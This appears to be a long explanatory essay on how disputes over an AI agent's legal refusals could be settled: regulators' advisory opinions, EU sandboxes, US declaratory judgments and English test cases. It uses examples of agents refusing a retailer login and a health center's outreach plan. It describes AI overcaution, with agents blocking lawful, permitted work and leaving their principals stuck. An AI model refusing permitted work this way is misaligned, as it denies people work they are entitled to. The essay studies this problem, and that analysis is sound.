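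Multiplying a harm by its probability also treats breaking a legal rule as acceptable at the right price. That is tolerable for the retailer's terms of service, since the usual remedy for a broken contract is money. It is harder to defend for a crime, which the legislature meant to forbid no matter how much the offender would pay. For crimes, the calculation can help decide whether a question deserves an answer, but an agent shouldn't commit a probable offence just because the expected harm is low.

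Courts also differ from the experts in learning-to-defer research. Montreuil and colleagues assume that consulting an expert does not change the outcome, but a court's ruling partly determines what the law is from then on. This makes a court's error rate hard to define, at least for the highest court. The researchers' system also receives the true outcome after every round, whereas an agent that refuses to log in may never learn whether logging in would have been lawful.

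Finally, the formula counts only the tasks of the party using it. A published ruling also helps other companies' customers, who pay nothing for it, so a question can be worth answering for society even when no single party would pay to ask it. Because a ruling would help those customers too, a retailer that expects to lose may prefer to leave the question open.

### What the agent does in the meantime

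Until the answer arrives, the sensible default is to hold the disputed step and carry on with the rest of the task. In the retailer example, the agent can collect prices from shops that permit automated access, set up the spreadsheet and leave one column blank.

The customer may be able to fill that column herself by logging in and copying the prices by hand. A good workaround like this will end many disputes before anyone has to settle them. It also affects whether to refer the dispute, because B is only what she loses compared with her next-best option. If copying by hand costs her $2,000 in time, B falls to $2,000, an external answer saves just $580, and the lawsuit pays for itself only after 173 tasks.

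She could also ask the retailer for permission, which costs almost nothing. But the retailer might reply with a letter forbidding the access, and under *Power Ventures* such a letter could make a later login unlawful. The agent should not write to the retailer without her approval.

If part of the disputed work has to proceed, the agent should choose reversible steps. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for a full reversal: someone has recorded the earlier state completely, the principal can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. Deleting a message does not meet the last condition if an outsider has already read it.

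Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools that agents use into five classes. Of the 203 tools outside the safest class, they put 115 in the least reversible one. These labels are drafts, and when one of the two authors reviewed 148 of the tools with AI assistance, he agreed with the label for 75 and rated 67 as less reversible than labelled. The disagreement suggests that an agent's designers could easily be too optimistic about what they can undo.

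Restoring an earlier version can also do damage. In the same paper's file tests, it erased changes that another person had made after the agent's edit. An agent that changes a shared document while a dispute is pending should therefore check for later edits before undoing its own.

A step that software can reverse may still be legally final. The customer can delete the price list, but if the login was unauthorized access, deleting it does not undo the offence. When the act itself would be the violation, the agent has to wait.

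Waiting can be harmful too. If a customer tells an agent to file a tax return that is due tonight, waiting may itself break the law. The agent should tell her at once which step it has paused and when the deadline falls, so that she can file the return herself. Waiting does little harm when a customer tells the agent to delete old records and it suspects that a court case requires her to keep them.

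### Who asks

An AI agent cannot bring the question itself. Courts hear cases from persons and organisations with standing (a recognized stake in the outcome), and an AI agent is neither. The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, does not change this. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, quote a standard American summary in which both the principal and the agent are persons, and they stress that AI agents are fundamentally software. O'Keefe and colleagues expect future agents to be able to consult lawyers in hard cases, but the client would still be a person or a company.

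So the applicant must be a person or a company, most obviously the customer or the deployer. The choice affects whom the answer protects. If the deployer asks whether it may offer a tool that logs in with customers' passwords, a favorable answer may protect the deployer but leave the customer exposed. The customer might be the one who needs protection, because the Perplexity ruling treated the user as the one accessing the site.

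The deployer has a stronger financial reason to apply than the customer, because it can count the savings on all its customers' tasks, while a customer with one task would save at most $5,900. The deployer could therefore pay, and the customer could join as an applicant if the body allows it. The developer also has a reason to apply when the refusal comes from the model's training, because the developer would have to change the model.

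### Facts, logs and the question

The applicant then has to establish what happened, and the agent's working record may be incomplete. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) warns that an agent usually proceeds silently, without recording what it did not know or what it assumed to fill the gaps. A later reviewer would see that the agent stopped at the login page, but not that it had looked for a letter from the retailer and found none.

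For the retailer example, a useful record would contain:

- the customer's exact request and the time she made it
- a saved copy of the retailer's terms, since the web page may change
- any letters or permissions from the retailer, and where the agent searched for them
- the computer or server from which the agent's requests would leave
- the version of the model and the instructions it was running under
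- the assumptions the agent made, marked as assumptions

The agent's explanation for refusing belongs in the file too, but it should not replace the record of what the agent read and did, because a model's stated reasons may not be the real cause of its answer.

The question should concern one act, by one party, under one law. "Is it legal for AI agents to collect prices?" is too broad to answer usefully. A better question is whether a customer violates the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act if an agent running on her own computer logs in to her account at a retailer with her password once a day and copies the prices, given that the retailer's terms forbid automated access and that it has sent her no objection. Whether she breaches the terms is a separate question.

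If a fact is in doubt, the applicant can ask for an answer for each possibility. For example, the body might say that the login is lawful until the retailer objects and unlawful afterwards. The agent can then still apply the answer if the retailer sends an objection next month.

### Confidentiality and admissions

Before sending a question, the applicant should check what it reveals. Court filings are usually public, and a regulator that receives a question may also be the one that prosecutes violations. The file might also contain passwords, other people's data or the customer's pricing plans, most of which the body doesn't need.

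A lawyer can help prepare the question in private, because attorney-client privilege generally keeps requests for legal advice out of an opponent's hands. The protection is less certain when a message also serves a business purpose. According to ACC Docket, a magazine for in-house lawyers, the US Supreme Court took up such messages in *In re Grand Jury* but dismissed the case without deciding it, which left the law uncertain. It is therefore safer to ask for legal advice in one note and discuss next month's prices in another. The customer's conversation with the agent might not be privileged, since the agent is not her lawyer.

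If an agent has refused to log in, referring the dispute is fairly safe, because asking about a planned login doesn't involve admitting anything. Asking about logins the agent has already carried out may amount to admitting an offence, so anyone in that position should see a lawyer before writing to a regulator. In the United States, the constitutional right against self-incrimination protects people from being forced to testify against themselves, but it doesn't cover what they volunteer, and companies don't have it.

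Applicants who fear admitting something may also be tempted to leave facts out. Suppose the retailer sent the customer a letter last month telling her to stop, and she omits it. The regulator replies that the login is lawful. That may be correct for a customer who received no letter, but the answer doesn't protect her, and an agent that relies on it may do what the retailer forbade.

Even a moderate risk of error about the facts can eliminate the benefit of asking. If there is a 30 percent chance that the application misstates a fact that would reverse the answer, a body that errs on the law only 5 percent of the time will give the wrong answer for the real case about 32 percent of the time. At that error rate, the $5,900 saving in the retailer example disappears, even before fees.

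Checking the facts first can therefore be worth the money. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) makes the general point that an expert who is a poor choice unaided can become the best choice if extra information improves the expert's answer by more than the information costs. Suppose the customer is unsure whether the agent's requests are sent from her own computer, and there is a 20 percent chance that she is wrong about this and that the correct fact would reverse the answer. An engineer's report that settled the point would be worth up to $3,960 to her.

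## Asking a regulator for an advisory opinion

Asking a regulator for an advisory opinion usually costs far less than a lawsuit, and the applicant doesn't need an opponent. But a regulator gives opinions only on the laws it administers, and many laws have no process for requesting one. The customer who wants the retailer's prices would probably find nobody to ask. The US Justice Department gives advance opinions under a few statutes, including the one against bribing foreign officials, but not under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

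Health care providers have more success getting advisory opinions. Suppose a community health center offers free childcare and meals as well as medical treatment, and uses an AI agent to handle its bookings. The director tells the agent to ask people who come for the free services whether they have seen a doctor in the past year, and to offer an appointment to those who haven't. The agent refuses because it thinks the free meals might violate the Anti-Kickback Statute, a federal law that makes it a crime to offer something of value to attract business that a federal health program pays for.

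A real health center asked nearly the same question in its own name, without an AI agent. The Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services, which polices fraud against federal health programs, answered on 4 April 2025. *HHS-OIG Year in Review*, a survey of the office's work by the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims, describes the plan. The center would give people an alphabetical list of local providers, including itself and any other provider that wanted to join. It would book appointments for those who chose the center, refer the others elsewhere, and continue to offer everyone its free services. The office concluded that the statute applied to this arrangement, but that the risk of fraud was low enough to approve it. An agent that refused would have correctly identified a legal problem, but it would also have blocked an arrangement the regulator was willing to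 allow.

### Making a request

According to HHS-OIG's *Advisory Opinions FAQs*, an applicant must be a party to the arrangement or plan to become one. The office rejects hypothetical cases, "model" arrangements, general questions of interpretation and questions about someone else's business. The director could therefore apply, but the company that trained the agent could not unless it was also part of the arrangement. The office also won't decide what goods or services are worth on the open market, or whether someone is a genuine employee, so a dispute that depends on either point needs another forum.

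The applicant must name the parties, describe the arrangement in detail and attach the relevant documents, or drafts if the arrangement hasn't started. Someone with authority to bind the applicant, such as a corporation's chief executive, must certify that the description is true and complete. False statements are punishable under federal criminal law. If the arrangement is still only planned, the applicant must also certify that it intends in good faith to go ahead, though it may make that intention conditional on a favorable opinion.

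If an AI agent will carry out the plan, the chief executive has to vouch for what the agent will do. If the agent behaves differently from one run to the next, this is harder than vouching for a written staff procedure.

The office charges the applicant for the cost of its work, which it estimates at $5,000 to $8,000 for the simplest requests and about $10,000 or more for complex ones. An applicant can ask for an estimate first, or set a dollar amount at which the office must contact it. The applicant also pays its own lawyers and any outside expert the office consults. If anyone sold an opinion on the price-collecting login for $8,000, the opinion would pay for itself after two tasks, compared with 17 for the $100,000 lawsuit.

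According to HHS-OIG's *Advisory Opinion Process*, the office accepts a request, rejects it or asks for more information within 10 business days. It then has 60 days to answer. Under the regulation in eCFR, the federal government's online code, that period begins only when the office formally accepts the request. The period pauses while the office waits for missing facts or an expert's report.

The office gives no average for how long applicants actually wait. One practitioner quoted in AAPC's *OIG Advisory Opinion Process Can Be Long, Arduous and Costly*, an undated trade article, estimates that getting an opinion "could easily take six months or longer." Even the official timetable is far too slow for a booking agent in the middle of a conversation.

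An applicant can withdraw at any time before the office issues the opinion, but it still owes the fees incurred by then. Under the regulation, the office may keep the papers and use them for other government purposes. Applying is voluntary, and prosecutors can't use a failure to apply as evidence that someone intended to break the law.

The office answers few requests. Bass, Berry & Sims count 22 opinions in 2022, 15 in 2023, 13 in 2024 and 12 in 2025. Output has since recovered, and HHS-OIG's running list, *Advisory Opinions*, had reached the twentieth opinion of 2026 by 12 November. Even so, a scheme of this size could settle a few recurring questions for AI agents but could not handle individual refusals.

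### What the opinion means

A favorable opinion binds the health department and protects the applicant from the inspector general's administrative sanctions if the arrangement matches the facts in the request. An unfavorable opinion means that the arrangement carries too much risk for the inspector general's office to promise immunity in advance. It doesn't forbid the applicant from going ahead, and it isn't a finding that the arrangement breaks the Anti-Kickback Statute, because a violation depends on the parties' intent, which the office doesn't assess.

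A favorable opinion therefore gives the director good grounds for telling the agent to proceed, but an unfavorable one leaves open whether the agent's refusal was legally correct. The agent would be wrong to treat an unfavorable opinion as a prohibition. Bass, Berry & Sims stress that the standard for approval is high. The office's stated aim is to protect only arrangements that pose "little or no risk of fraud or abuse," so some lawful plans will not receive a favorable opinion.

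Nine of the eleven opinions the office numbered 26-10 to 26-20 were favorable. That share is probably higher than an applicant's actual chance of a favorable opinion, because applicants who expect an unfavorable one can withdraw before the office issues it.

The office may also modify or end an opinion if the law changes, if medical science reveals new risks, or if the arrangement works differently in practice from what the applicant described. In June 2026 it ended a 2021 opinion and replaced it with one on the current version of the arrangement, in which a drug manufacturer gives patients free eye drops to reduce a side effect of its product. Applicants who relied on the old opinion in good faith stay protected for what they did before the change, as long as they gave full and accurate facts and stop promptly when the office tells them to.

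The applicant has to notice such changes and ask for a modification, because the office doesn't watch for them. For the health center, these would include changes to the agent. If an update led the agent to put the center at the top of the list, the opinion would no longer describe what was happening.

### The Federal Election Commission

The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers US campaign finance law, has more generous formal rules for advisory opinions. It charges no fee, and by statute it must answer a complete request within 60 days, or within 20 days if a candidate asks during the 60 days before her election. It publishes each request and takes public comments before it votes. Like the inspector general, it accepts only questions about specific activities that the applicant is carrying out or plans to carry out.

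More people can rely on an FEC opinion than on one from the inspector general, which protects only the applicant. An FEC opinion also protects anyone whose activity is "indistinguishable in all its material aspects" from the one the commission considered, if that person acts on the opinion in good faith. This would suit AI agents well, because one opinion could cover every campaign whose agent does the same thing, while under the inspector general's rule each campaign would need its own.

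The weakness is that an opinion needs four votes. The commission has six seats, and the law requires more than one party to be represented. The Congressional Research Service notes that four members sometimes struggle to agree even when all six seats are full.

Since May 2025 the commission has had too few members to issue any opinion. According to CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce the law* (2026), one commissioner left in January 2025 for a job with the vice president, and President Trump removed another a few weeks later. A third had resigned by the end of April, which left the commission one short of the four members it needs. A fourth left in October. The FEC's *Statement on One Year Without Quorum* (2026) confirms that the commission could not issue advisory opinions, make rules or resolve enforcement cases.

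This was the agency's fourth such lapse and the first since 2020. By 2 December 2026 it had lasted about 19 months. Greenwood (2026), in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*, reports that a Senate committee had approved two nominees the day before, whose confirmation would restore the quorum.

People kept requesting opinions in the meantime. In April 2026 Anna Paulina Luna, a member of Congress, asked whether she could use campaign money to pay for childcare while she voted and attended hearings. An official replied the next day that the commission could not issue opinions until it had a quorum. Another member asked whether trading on prediction markets could count as a campaign contribution and received a similar reply. The commission's staff still answer candidates' questions about the law, but only the commission can issue the formal opinion that protects the person who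 relies on it.

Luna told CBS News that she was operating in a "gray area" and did not want to get into trouble. Adav Noti, a former FEC lawyer who now runs a group that favors stricter enforcement, said others had pushed the boundaries because enforcement was lacking. An AI agent that refuses when in doubt would similarly put its principal in Luna's position. A campaign with a less careful agent would go ahead and probably face no penalty for now.

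The president dismissed the inspector general in January 2025, and her successor took office only in late December, but the office still issued 12 opinions that year. This is probably because staff under an acting head can sign an opinion, while the FEC's rules require four votes. Anyone designing a channel for AI agents should prefer a body that can keep issuing opinions when its top posts are vacant.

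### Customs rulings

Some regulators do answer questions in large numbers. US Customs and Border Protection tells importers in advance how it will classify their goods, which determines the tariff. The agency charges nothing for these rulings and generally answers simple requests within 30 days. In *United States v. Mead Corp.* (2001), the Supreme Court put their number at 10,000 to 15,000 a year. The figure is old, but it is several hundred times the number of advisory opinions the inspector general issues each year.

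Customs can work at this rate because the questions are narrow. An importer describes the product or sends a sample, and an official finds the matching entry in a detailed tariff schedule. Nobody's intent matters, and there is usually no absent third party who would dispute the importer's account. The price-collecting login is poorly suited to this process because the answer may depend on a letter from the retailer or on which computer sends the request. A more suitable question would be whether a machine part requires an export license, which an agent might need to know before placing an overseas order.

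The agency publishes rulings in a searchable database, though under its regulations, other importers should not rely on them. It must generally give public notice and invite comments before revoking a ruling that has been in effect for at least 60 days. That notice would give the operator of an AI agent time to change the agent's instructions.

### Prior consultation and sandboxes in the European Union

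Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organization that plans a risky use of personal data must first assess the risks. If the assessment shows a high risk that the organization cannot reduce, Article 36 requires it to consult the data protection authority before it starts. An employer might have to do this if it wanted an AI agent to read all its workers' sick notes and predict who will be absent.

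The authority has up to eight weeks to reply and can add six more for a complex case. It can also pause the deadline while it waits for information. If it thinks the plan would violate the regulation, it must give written advice and can also use its other powers, including a ban on the data use.

Article 36 doesn't require the authority to issue a letter of approval. If the authority doesn't respond, the employer knows only that the authority raised no objection in time, and the employer can still be fined. Prior consultation can therefore confirm that an agent was right to refuse, but it is less useful for showing that a refusal was mistaken. The inspector general's opinions are more useful for showing that a refusal was mistaken than that it was right, because approval carries legal weight and disapproval settles little.

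The EU's AI Act offers more protection through regulatory sandboxes. In a sandbox, a company develops or tests an AI system for a limited time under a plan agreed with a regulator, which gives guidance throughout. Under Article 57, authorities may not fine the company for infringing the AI Act if it keeps to the plan and follows their guidance in good faith. This protection covers other laws, such as the GDPR, only if the authorities responsible for those laws took an active part in supervising the project and gave guidance on compliance.

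A company that tests an AI system in a sandbox remains liable for harm to others, so a retailer damaged by a price-collecting agent during testing could still sue. The sandbox protects the company that builds the system, and a shopper who uses the finished product doesn't benefit directly. Most of the guidance would concern whether the system complies with the AI Act, not whether a particular login is lawful.

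Many countries may not have a sandbox for some time. The act originally required each member state to have one by 2 August 2026. FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act Gets First Major Update* (2026) reports that negotiators agreed in May 2026 to move the deadline to 2 August 2027. The delay was part of a package of amendments, which Parliament adopted on 16 June, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

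The amendments also open another route by letting the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, set up an EU-wide sandbox with priority for smaller companies, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. New provisions on sandbox access and real-world testing have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*.

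### The United Kingdom's AI and Digital Hub

A company with a new AI product may have to satisfy several regulators at once. For example, an agent that moves money between a customer's accounts raises questions of both financial regulation and data protection. Four British regulators, for competition, financial services, data protection and communications, cooperate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). They ran a year-long pilot of the AI and Digital Hub, a shared advice service for such cases.

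Regulation Tomorrow's *DRCF AI & Digital Hub pilot report* (2025) describes the advice as free and informal. The DRCF counted 30 applications to the hub in the pilot year. The hub gave full responses to 9 organizations and some help to 11 more. The other 10 applications did not meet the entry criteria or went no further, for example because the applicant stopped replying. The hub gave fewer full responses than even the inspector general did in 2025, although the DRCF had paid for a campaign to attract applicants.

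The forum commissioned a consultancy, the Centre for Strategy & Evaluation Services, to evaluate the service independently, using interviews, documents and feedback. In its October 2025 report, the forum concluded that a joint hub can offer significant value to innovators and regulators. That is the view of the bodies that ran the service, and nine full responses are little evidence to judge it by. The DRCF's *Laying the foundations for cross-regulatory innovation support* (2025) says the lessons are informing the next phase of its work.

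A joint answer would still help the operator of an AI agent by reducing the risk that one regulator approves a plan and another objects. Informal advice doesn't give the legal protection of an American advisory opinion, but a company could show that it had asked for advice and followed it, which might count in its favor later.

### Why a dispute may continue

A favorable opinion for the health center would bind the health department but no other part of the government. A separate law restricts doctors' referrals to businesses in which they have a financial interest, and the center would have to ask a different agency within the department about that law. A third law covers kickbacks involving laboratories and addiction treatment, and the inspector general's office does not give opinions on it. An agent that refused on all three grounds could still have two grounds for refusing after the center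 received a favorable opinion.

A court may also disagree with the regulator, and an opinion does not stop a private party such as the retailer from suing.

The applicant also has to consider that the regulator may enforce the law it is interpreting. The inspector general's office gives opinions on the Anti-Kickback Statute, but it also investigates fraud and can exclude a provider from federal health programs, which could put a clinic out of business. Under procedures it adopted in 1998, it consults the Justice Department, which prosecutes crimes under the statute, on its opinions. A center whose agent has been making the offers for a year would have to give a signed and certified account of them to an office that could investigate it.

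The regulator's double role as adviser and enforcer also makes its opinion valuable. A private lawyer can say that a plan looks safe, but only the office that would impose a sanction can promise not to. Separating the two roles would make it safer to ask for an opinion, but that opinion would not bind the enforcer unless the legislature made it binding.

Defenders of advisory opinions can fairly say that counting applicants understates the opinions' effect, because agencies publish them. The inspector general removes the applicants' names and posts each opinion online. In Goodwin's *2026 OIG Advisory Opinions* (2026), the lawyer Matt Wetzel compares three opinions on research programs that waived patients' costs, which had 260, 1,500 and 2,500 participants. He concludes that the office accepted much the same safeguards at each size, including informed consent, ethical oversight and a ban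 on advertising the subsidy. A company planning a similar program would know roughly which safeguards to include.

The practitioner in the AAPC article suggests doing this deliberately, by reading old opinions and designing an arrangement to match one the office has approved. An AI agent could do the same in seconds. When it refuses the director's request, it could propose the alphabetical list and offer to include every willing provider. She might accept, which would end the dispute without a fee or a wait.

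An advisory opinion doesn't protect someone who copies the arrangement it approved, and she can't even introduce the opinion as evidence in her defense. Agents also might not use published opinions well, since supplying the text of EU legislation made almost no difference to the agent that Lichkovski and colleagues tested. Opinions might work better than legislation because they describe concrete steps, but nobody seems to have tested this.

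### Questions about AI agents

No regulator is known to have issued an opinion on whether an AI agent was right to refuse a task or to carry one out. The closest request by subject came in July 2026, when two members of Congress asked the FEC and two other agencies to help ensure AI chatbots did not give voters false information about the midterm elections. One of the FEC's two remaining commissioners replied that it "cannot proceed" without a quorum. The request concerned what chatbots tell voters, so even a full answer would not have settled whether an agent's own action was lawful.

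In June 2026, the inspector general issued an unfavorable opinion about a home health agency that paid a vendor for online referral software. The question was whether the payment was improper, not whether the software had done anything wrong.

The lack of precedents may matter less than it seems. The law places duties on persons, so an opinion about what a health center may do should usually hold whether its staff or its software makes the offer. The opinion becomes harder to rely on when automation changes a fact that the regulator considered. For example, a receptionist might mention the center's doctors once, while an agent could send the same person a reminder every day until she books. The office approved a plan with safeguards against steering patients, so a center whose agent behaved like that would need to ask for a new opinion.

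## Asking a court for a declaratory judgment

A declaratory judgment, unlike a regulator's opinion, would bind the retailer as well as the customer. She would name the retailer as the defendant and ask a judge to declare that her agent's logins do not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

American federal courts have had this power since 1934. The U.S. Code's *Creation of remedy* section, part of the Declaratory Judgment Act, allows a federal court to declare the rights of any interested party "in a case of actual controversy," even if that party seeks no other remedy. The declaration has the force of a final judgment, and the loser can appeal. If the retailer later ignored the ruling, the customer could ask the court for further relief, which it may grant after giving the retailer notice and a hearing.

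Even if she won, the retailer could still close her account, since a ruling that her logins are lawful doesn't oblige a shop to keep her as a customer. Federal prosecutors would not be parties to the case, so the declaration would not formally bind them, though they would probably hesitate to charge her for something a court had just declared lawful. The act excludes most disputes over federal taxes. If an agent refuses to claim a deduction because it thinks the deduction is illegal, the taxpayer generally can't ask a federal court to declare that she may claim it.

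### What counts as a real dispute

The US Constitution lets federal courts decide only "cases" and "controversies." The US Department of Justice's *Declaratory Actions*, an archived guide for government lawyers, explains that they therefore cannot issue declarations on hypothetical, academic or theoretical problems. A customer who only wonders whether her agent may log in to shops would not get a declaration.

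A harder case is someone who has a real opponent but has avoided trouble by giving in. The leading decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's *MedImmune, Inc. v. Genentech, Inc.* (2007). MedImmune made a drug that brought in more than 80 percent of its sales revenue. Genentech wrote that a new patent covered the drug and that Genentech expected royalties under an existing license. MedImmune thought the patent was invalid, but if it refused to pay and lost, a court could triple the damages and ban sales of the drug. So it paid under protest and asked for a declaration that it owed nothing. The lower courts dismissed the case, reasoning that a company that keeps paying has no reason to fear a lawsuit.

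Eight of the nine justices disagreed. They asked whether the facts showed a substantial controversy, between parties with adverse legal interests, that was immediate and real enough to justify a declaration. The payments had not ended the controversy, because Genentech's threat had in effect forced MedImmune to make them.

The U.S. Supreme Court drew on older cases about threats from the government. In one from 1923, a state threatened to take a man's farm if he leased it to a foreigner, and he could challenge the law without first signing the lease. Justice Thomas dissented and would have made MedImmune break its license before suing.

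Under this ruling, someone whose agent has refused to log in to a retailer's site can ask a court whether the login would be lawful. She doesn't have to override the agent, log in and wait for the retailer to sue her.

### The customer against the retailer

The customer's dispute with the retailer probably meets the test if the retailer has told her to stop. The two want opposite things, the facts are specific (one account, one agent, one visit a day), and a letter threatening legal action makes the danger immediate.

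Her case is weaker without a letter. The retailer's terms forbid automated access, but companies don't enforce many of their terms. In a 1928 case that the justices discussed in 2007, a tenant asked the courts whether it had the right to demolish an old auditorium. One of the owners had disagreed with the tenant's reading of the lease, but only in a friendly private conversation a year before the suit, and the tenant lost because there was no controversy. The justices thought a tenant with a more active dispute would win today. They also pointed to a 1937 case in which an insurer could sue even though its policyholder had given no sign that he would sue. The customer might therefore not need a letter if she could show, for example, that the retailer had sued other people who used agents.

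Under *Power Ventures*, the letter also weakens her legal argument. She has a good argument if the retailer has never objected, but then she may have nobody to sue. She could ask a regulator about both situations, with and without an objection, but a court would treat one as hypothetical.

A judge might also ask whether the retailer or her own agent is holding her back. MedImmune paid because Genentech had threatened it, whereas the customer has no price list because her own agent refused to get it. If the agent would still refuse whatever the court decided, a declaration against the retailer would not get her the prices. She could reply that she has another agent ready to do the job and is waiting only because of the letter. No court seems to have considered this.

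She should ask the court to settle the whole dispute. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that a party may not use a declaration to test one defense early if the main controversy would remain unresolved. Asking only whether she or the deployer "accesses" the site might fail for that reason, so she should ask whether the logins violate the statute.

The judge may still decline to issue a declaration. Congress wrote that a court "may" declare the parties' rights, and the Supreme Court leaves that choice largely to trial judges because they can best see whether a declaration would be useful.

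### Suing the agent or the company behind it

The customer cannot sue the agent itself, because it isn't a legal person and could not be a party to the judgment. American courts do hear cases against things, such as ships or seized goods, but O'Keefe and colleagues point out that those cases decide people's rights in the thing. A suit between a customer and her agent involves only one person.

Suing the deployer works only if the customer and the deployer have something at stake between them. If the customer just wants the deployer to admit that the login is legal, they only disagree about the retailer's rights. The deployer isn't threatening her, and a ruling against the deployer would not bind the retailer.

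That changes if money depends on the answer. Suppose the deployer promised a business customer in writing that its agent would carry out every lawful task, and she withholds a $10,000 fee because the agent didn't collect the prices. The deployer replies that the task was unlawful and that she must pay. A court could then rule on whether the login was legal, because whether she owes the fee depends on it, much as MedImmune's royalties depended partly on whether the patent was valid. Few ordinary users could bring such a case, because consumer terms usually promise much less and often send disputes to arbitration.

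Federal courts would reject a case that a deployer arranged with a friendly customer, since both want a ruling that the logins are legal. In *United States v. Johnson* (1943), a tenant sued his landlord at the landlord's own request, under a false name and with a lawyer he had neither paid nor met. The landlord wanted a ruling that the rent control law was unconstitutional. The Supreme Court had the case dismissed because the two sides were not really opposed. In a similar suit between a deployer and its customer, nobody would argue for the retailer, yet other judges might follow the ruling in cases against retailers.

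Parties who want opposite answers, such as a retailer and a deployer, can agree on the facts, the question and a timetable, and the court will still have a controversy to decide.

### How long a case takes and what it costs

According to the U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Court — Judicial Caseload Profile* (2026), the median civil case in the year to 30 June 2026 ended 6.9 months after filing. For civil cases that went to trial, the median time from filing to trial was 33.7 months. For each judgeship, federal courts closed 581 cases that year, including criminal ones, and completed 15 trials, so the 6.9-month median mostly reflects cases that ended without a trial. A declaratory case would probably take between 6.9 and 33.7 months, since a judge can rule without a trial when the parties agree on the facts.

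The shorter figure is also unstable. It was 22.5 months a year earlier, probably because the courts closed a large batch of old cases that year. The median time to trial also varies by location. It was 38.4 months in the Southern District of New York, which includes Manhattan, and 66.4 months in Washington, DC. Tata (2026), in *2 'Rocket Dockets' And The Rules That Propel Them*, gives 16.4 months for the fastest federal trial court in 2025, the Southern District of Florida, and 17.9 months for the Eastern District of Virginia.

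The court statistics don't cover what the parties spend. The National Center for State Courts, a research organization, estimated in 2013 that a contract case taken through trial cost a median of about $91,000. Legal fees have risen since then, so the $100,000 figure for the lawsuit in the retailer example may be low. In the United States, each side usually pays its own lawyers, so the customer would not get this money back by winning.

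The delay affects the earlier calculation, in which a deployer recovered the cost of a $100,000 lawsuit over 17 later tasks. If the question comes up in one task a month and the case takes the median time to reach trial, about 33 such tasks will pass before the ruling. The deployer will then need another 17 months to recover its costs, so the law, the retailer's website and the agent would all have to stay much the same for more than four years. If the question came up 17 times a day, the deployer would recover the money on the first day after the ruling.

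### Asking for a speedy hearing

Under the U.S. Code's *Rule 57. Declaratory Judgment* (2010), a federal court "may order a speedy hearing" to move a declaratory case ahead of others, and it can grant a declaration even if another adequate remedy exists. Yarger, Johnson and Baumann (2019), in *What To Consider Before Filing For A Rule 57 Speedy Hearing*, count similar provisions in 32 states and the District of Columbia. They are surprised at how rarely anyone litigates over these provisions.

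From the few reported decisions, they identify three things that judges consider, one of which is urgency. In 1994, the National Basketball Association wanted to know whether its draft and salary cap violated antitrust law, and the draft was only weeks away. The court held a full trial less than two weeks after a judge received the case. A former employee who waited more than a year to challenge his noncompete clause did not get a quick trial, because his delay suggested that the matter was not urgent. A deployer that has tolerated refusals for a year should expect the same response.

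Judges also look for a narrow factual dispute and for a ruling that would end the case or most of it. In a 2008 case, a power company and a railroad disagreed over whether a contract covered coal shipments to a particular plant. The court agreed to an early hearing because this was a fairly simple question of contract interpretation and the answer would probably decide the case.

The customer's dispute could meet all three conditions if she and the retailer agreed on where the agent's requests come from and which letters the retailer had sent. If they disagreed about either, she would need time to collect evidence and would be less likely to get an early hearing.

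Two weeks is exceptional. Yarger and colleagues report that an expedited case more often takes months. In one quick case, a novelist wanted to end a contract with his human agent before his book came out, and the court ruled about two months after he sued. Judges can't go much faster, because a declaration is a final decision and the defendant has a constitutional right to prepare a case against it. A preliminary injunction, like the one Amazon won against Perplexity in March 2026, can come sooner because it is only temporary.

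### Courts that answer without a live dispute

Some courts will answer a legal question before anyone has sued. The high courts of about ten American states, including Massachusetts and Maine, give advisory opinions, but generally only to the governor or the legislature. In Canada, the federal cabinet can refer an important legal question to the Supreme Court, and provincial cabinets can refer questions to their own appeal courts. The answers are formally advisory, but governments treat them as settling the law.

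In a reference, the court can also appoint a lawyer to argue a side that nobody else will. In 1996, the Canadian government asked the Supreme Court whether Quebec could secede on its own. Quebec's government refused to take part, so the court appointed a lawyer to argue the case for secession. The court answered in August 1998, almost two years later.

A customer or deployer cannot start a Canadian reference and would have to persuade a government to do it. That is plausible only for a question that affects many people, such as whether an AI agent may sign a form that a statute requires a "person" to sign.

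England has a procedure that private parties can start. English courts generally refuse to decide hypothetical issues, but in 2015 they began a two-year pilot that allowed them to do so for the financial markets. Clifford Chance's *English judiciary establishes a specialist court for the financial markets* (2015) describes the pilot as a major innovation. Both parties had to consent and be active in the market concerned, and a trade body could take part to make sure the court heard every argument. The loser normally pays the winner's costs in England, but would not have to under the pilot.

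The Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction 63AA* sets out the current rules of this Financial Markets Test Case Scheme. The claim must raise an issue of general importance on which the market needs immediately relevant guidance from an English court. Neither party needs a present claim against the other. According to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's FAQ *Financial list*, the court must still be satisfied that someone will argue for each opposing interest. The case between the friendly landlord and tenant lacked this protection against one-sided argument.

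Nobody used the pilot scheme for several years, until the first test case in 2020. HSF Kramer (2017), a law firm, reported that the judges wanted to extend the pilot partly because the parties in one "very serious potential piece of litigation" had considered using it, though they had not gone ahead.

The retailer example would not qualify because it does not concern financial markets, but a dispute over an AI trading agent might. If banks and investment funds disagreed about whether an agent's acceptance of an offer binds the fund that uses it, they could ask the court to decide before a trade went wrong.

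### The insurance case of 2020

When the British government closed businesses during the Covid-19 pandemic, many owners claimed on their business interruption insurance, and some insurers refused to pay. Most of the disputed policies covered losses from an infectious disease or from an official order that stopped people entering the premises. Owners and insurers disagreed about whether this wording applied to a national shutdown.

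The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, took the question to court on behalf of the policyholders. It chose 21 types of policy from eight insurers as a representative sample. The outcome might affect about 370,000 policyholders, across 700 types of policy and 60 insurers. The UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2021) notes that the FCA brought the case under an agreement with the eight insurers.

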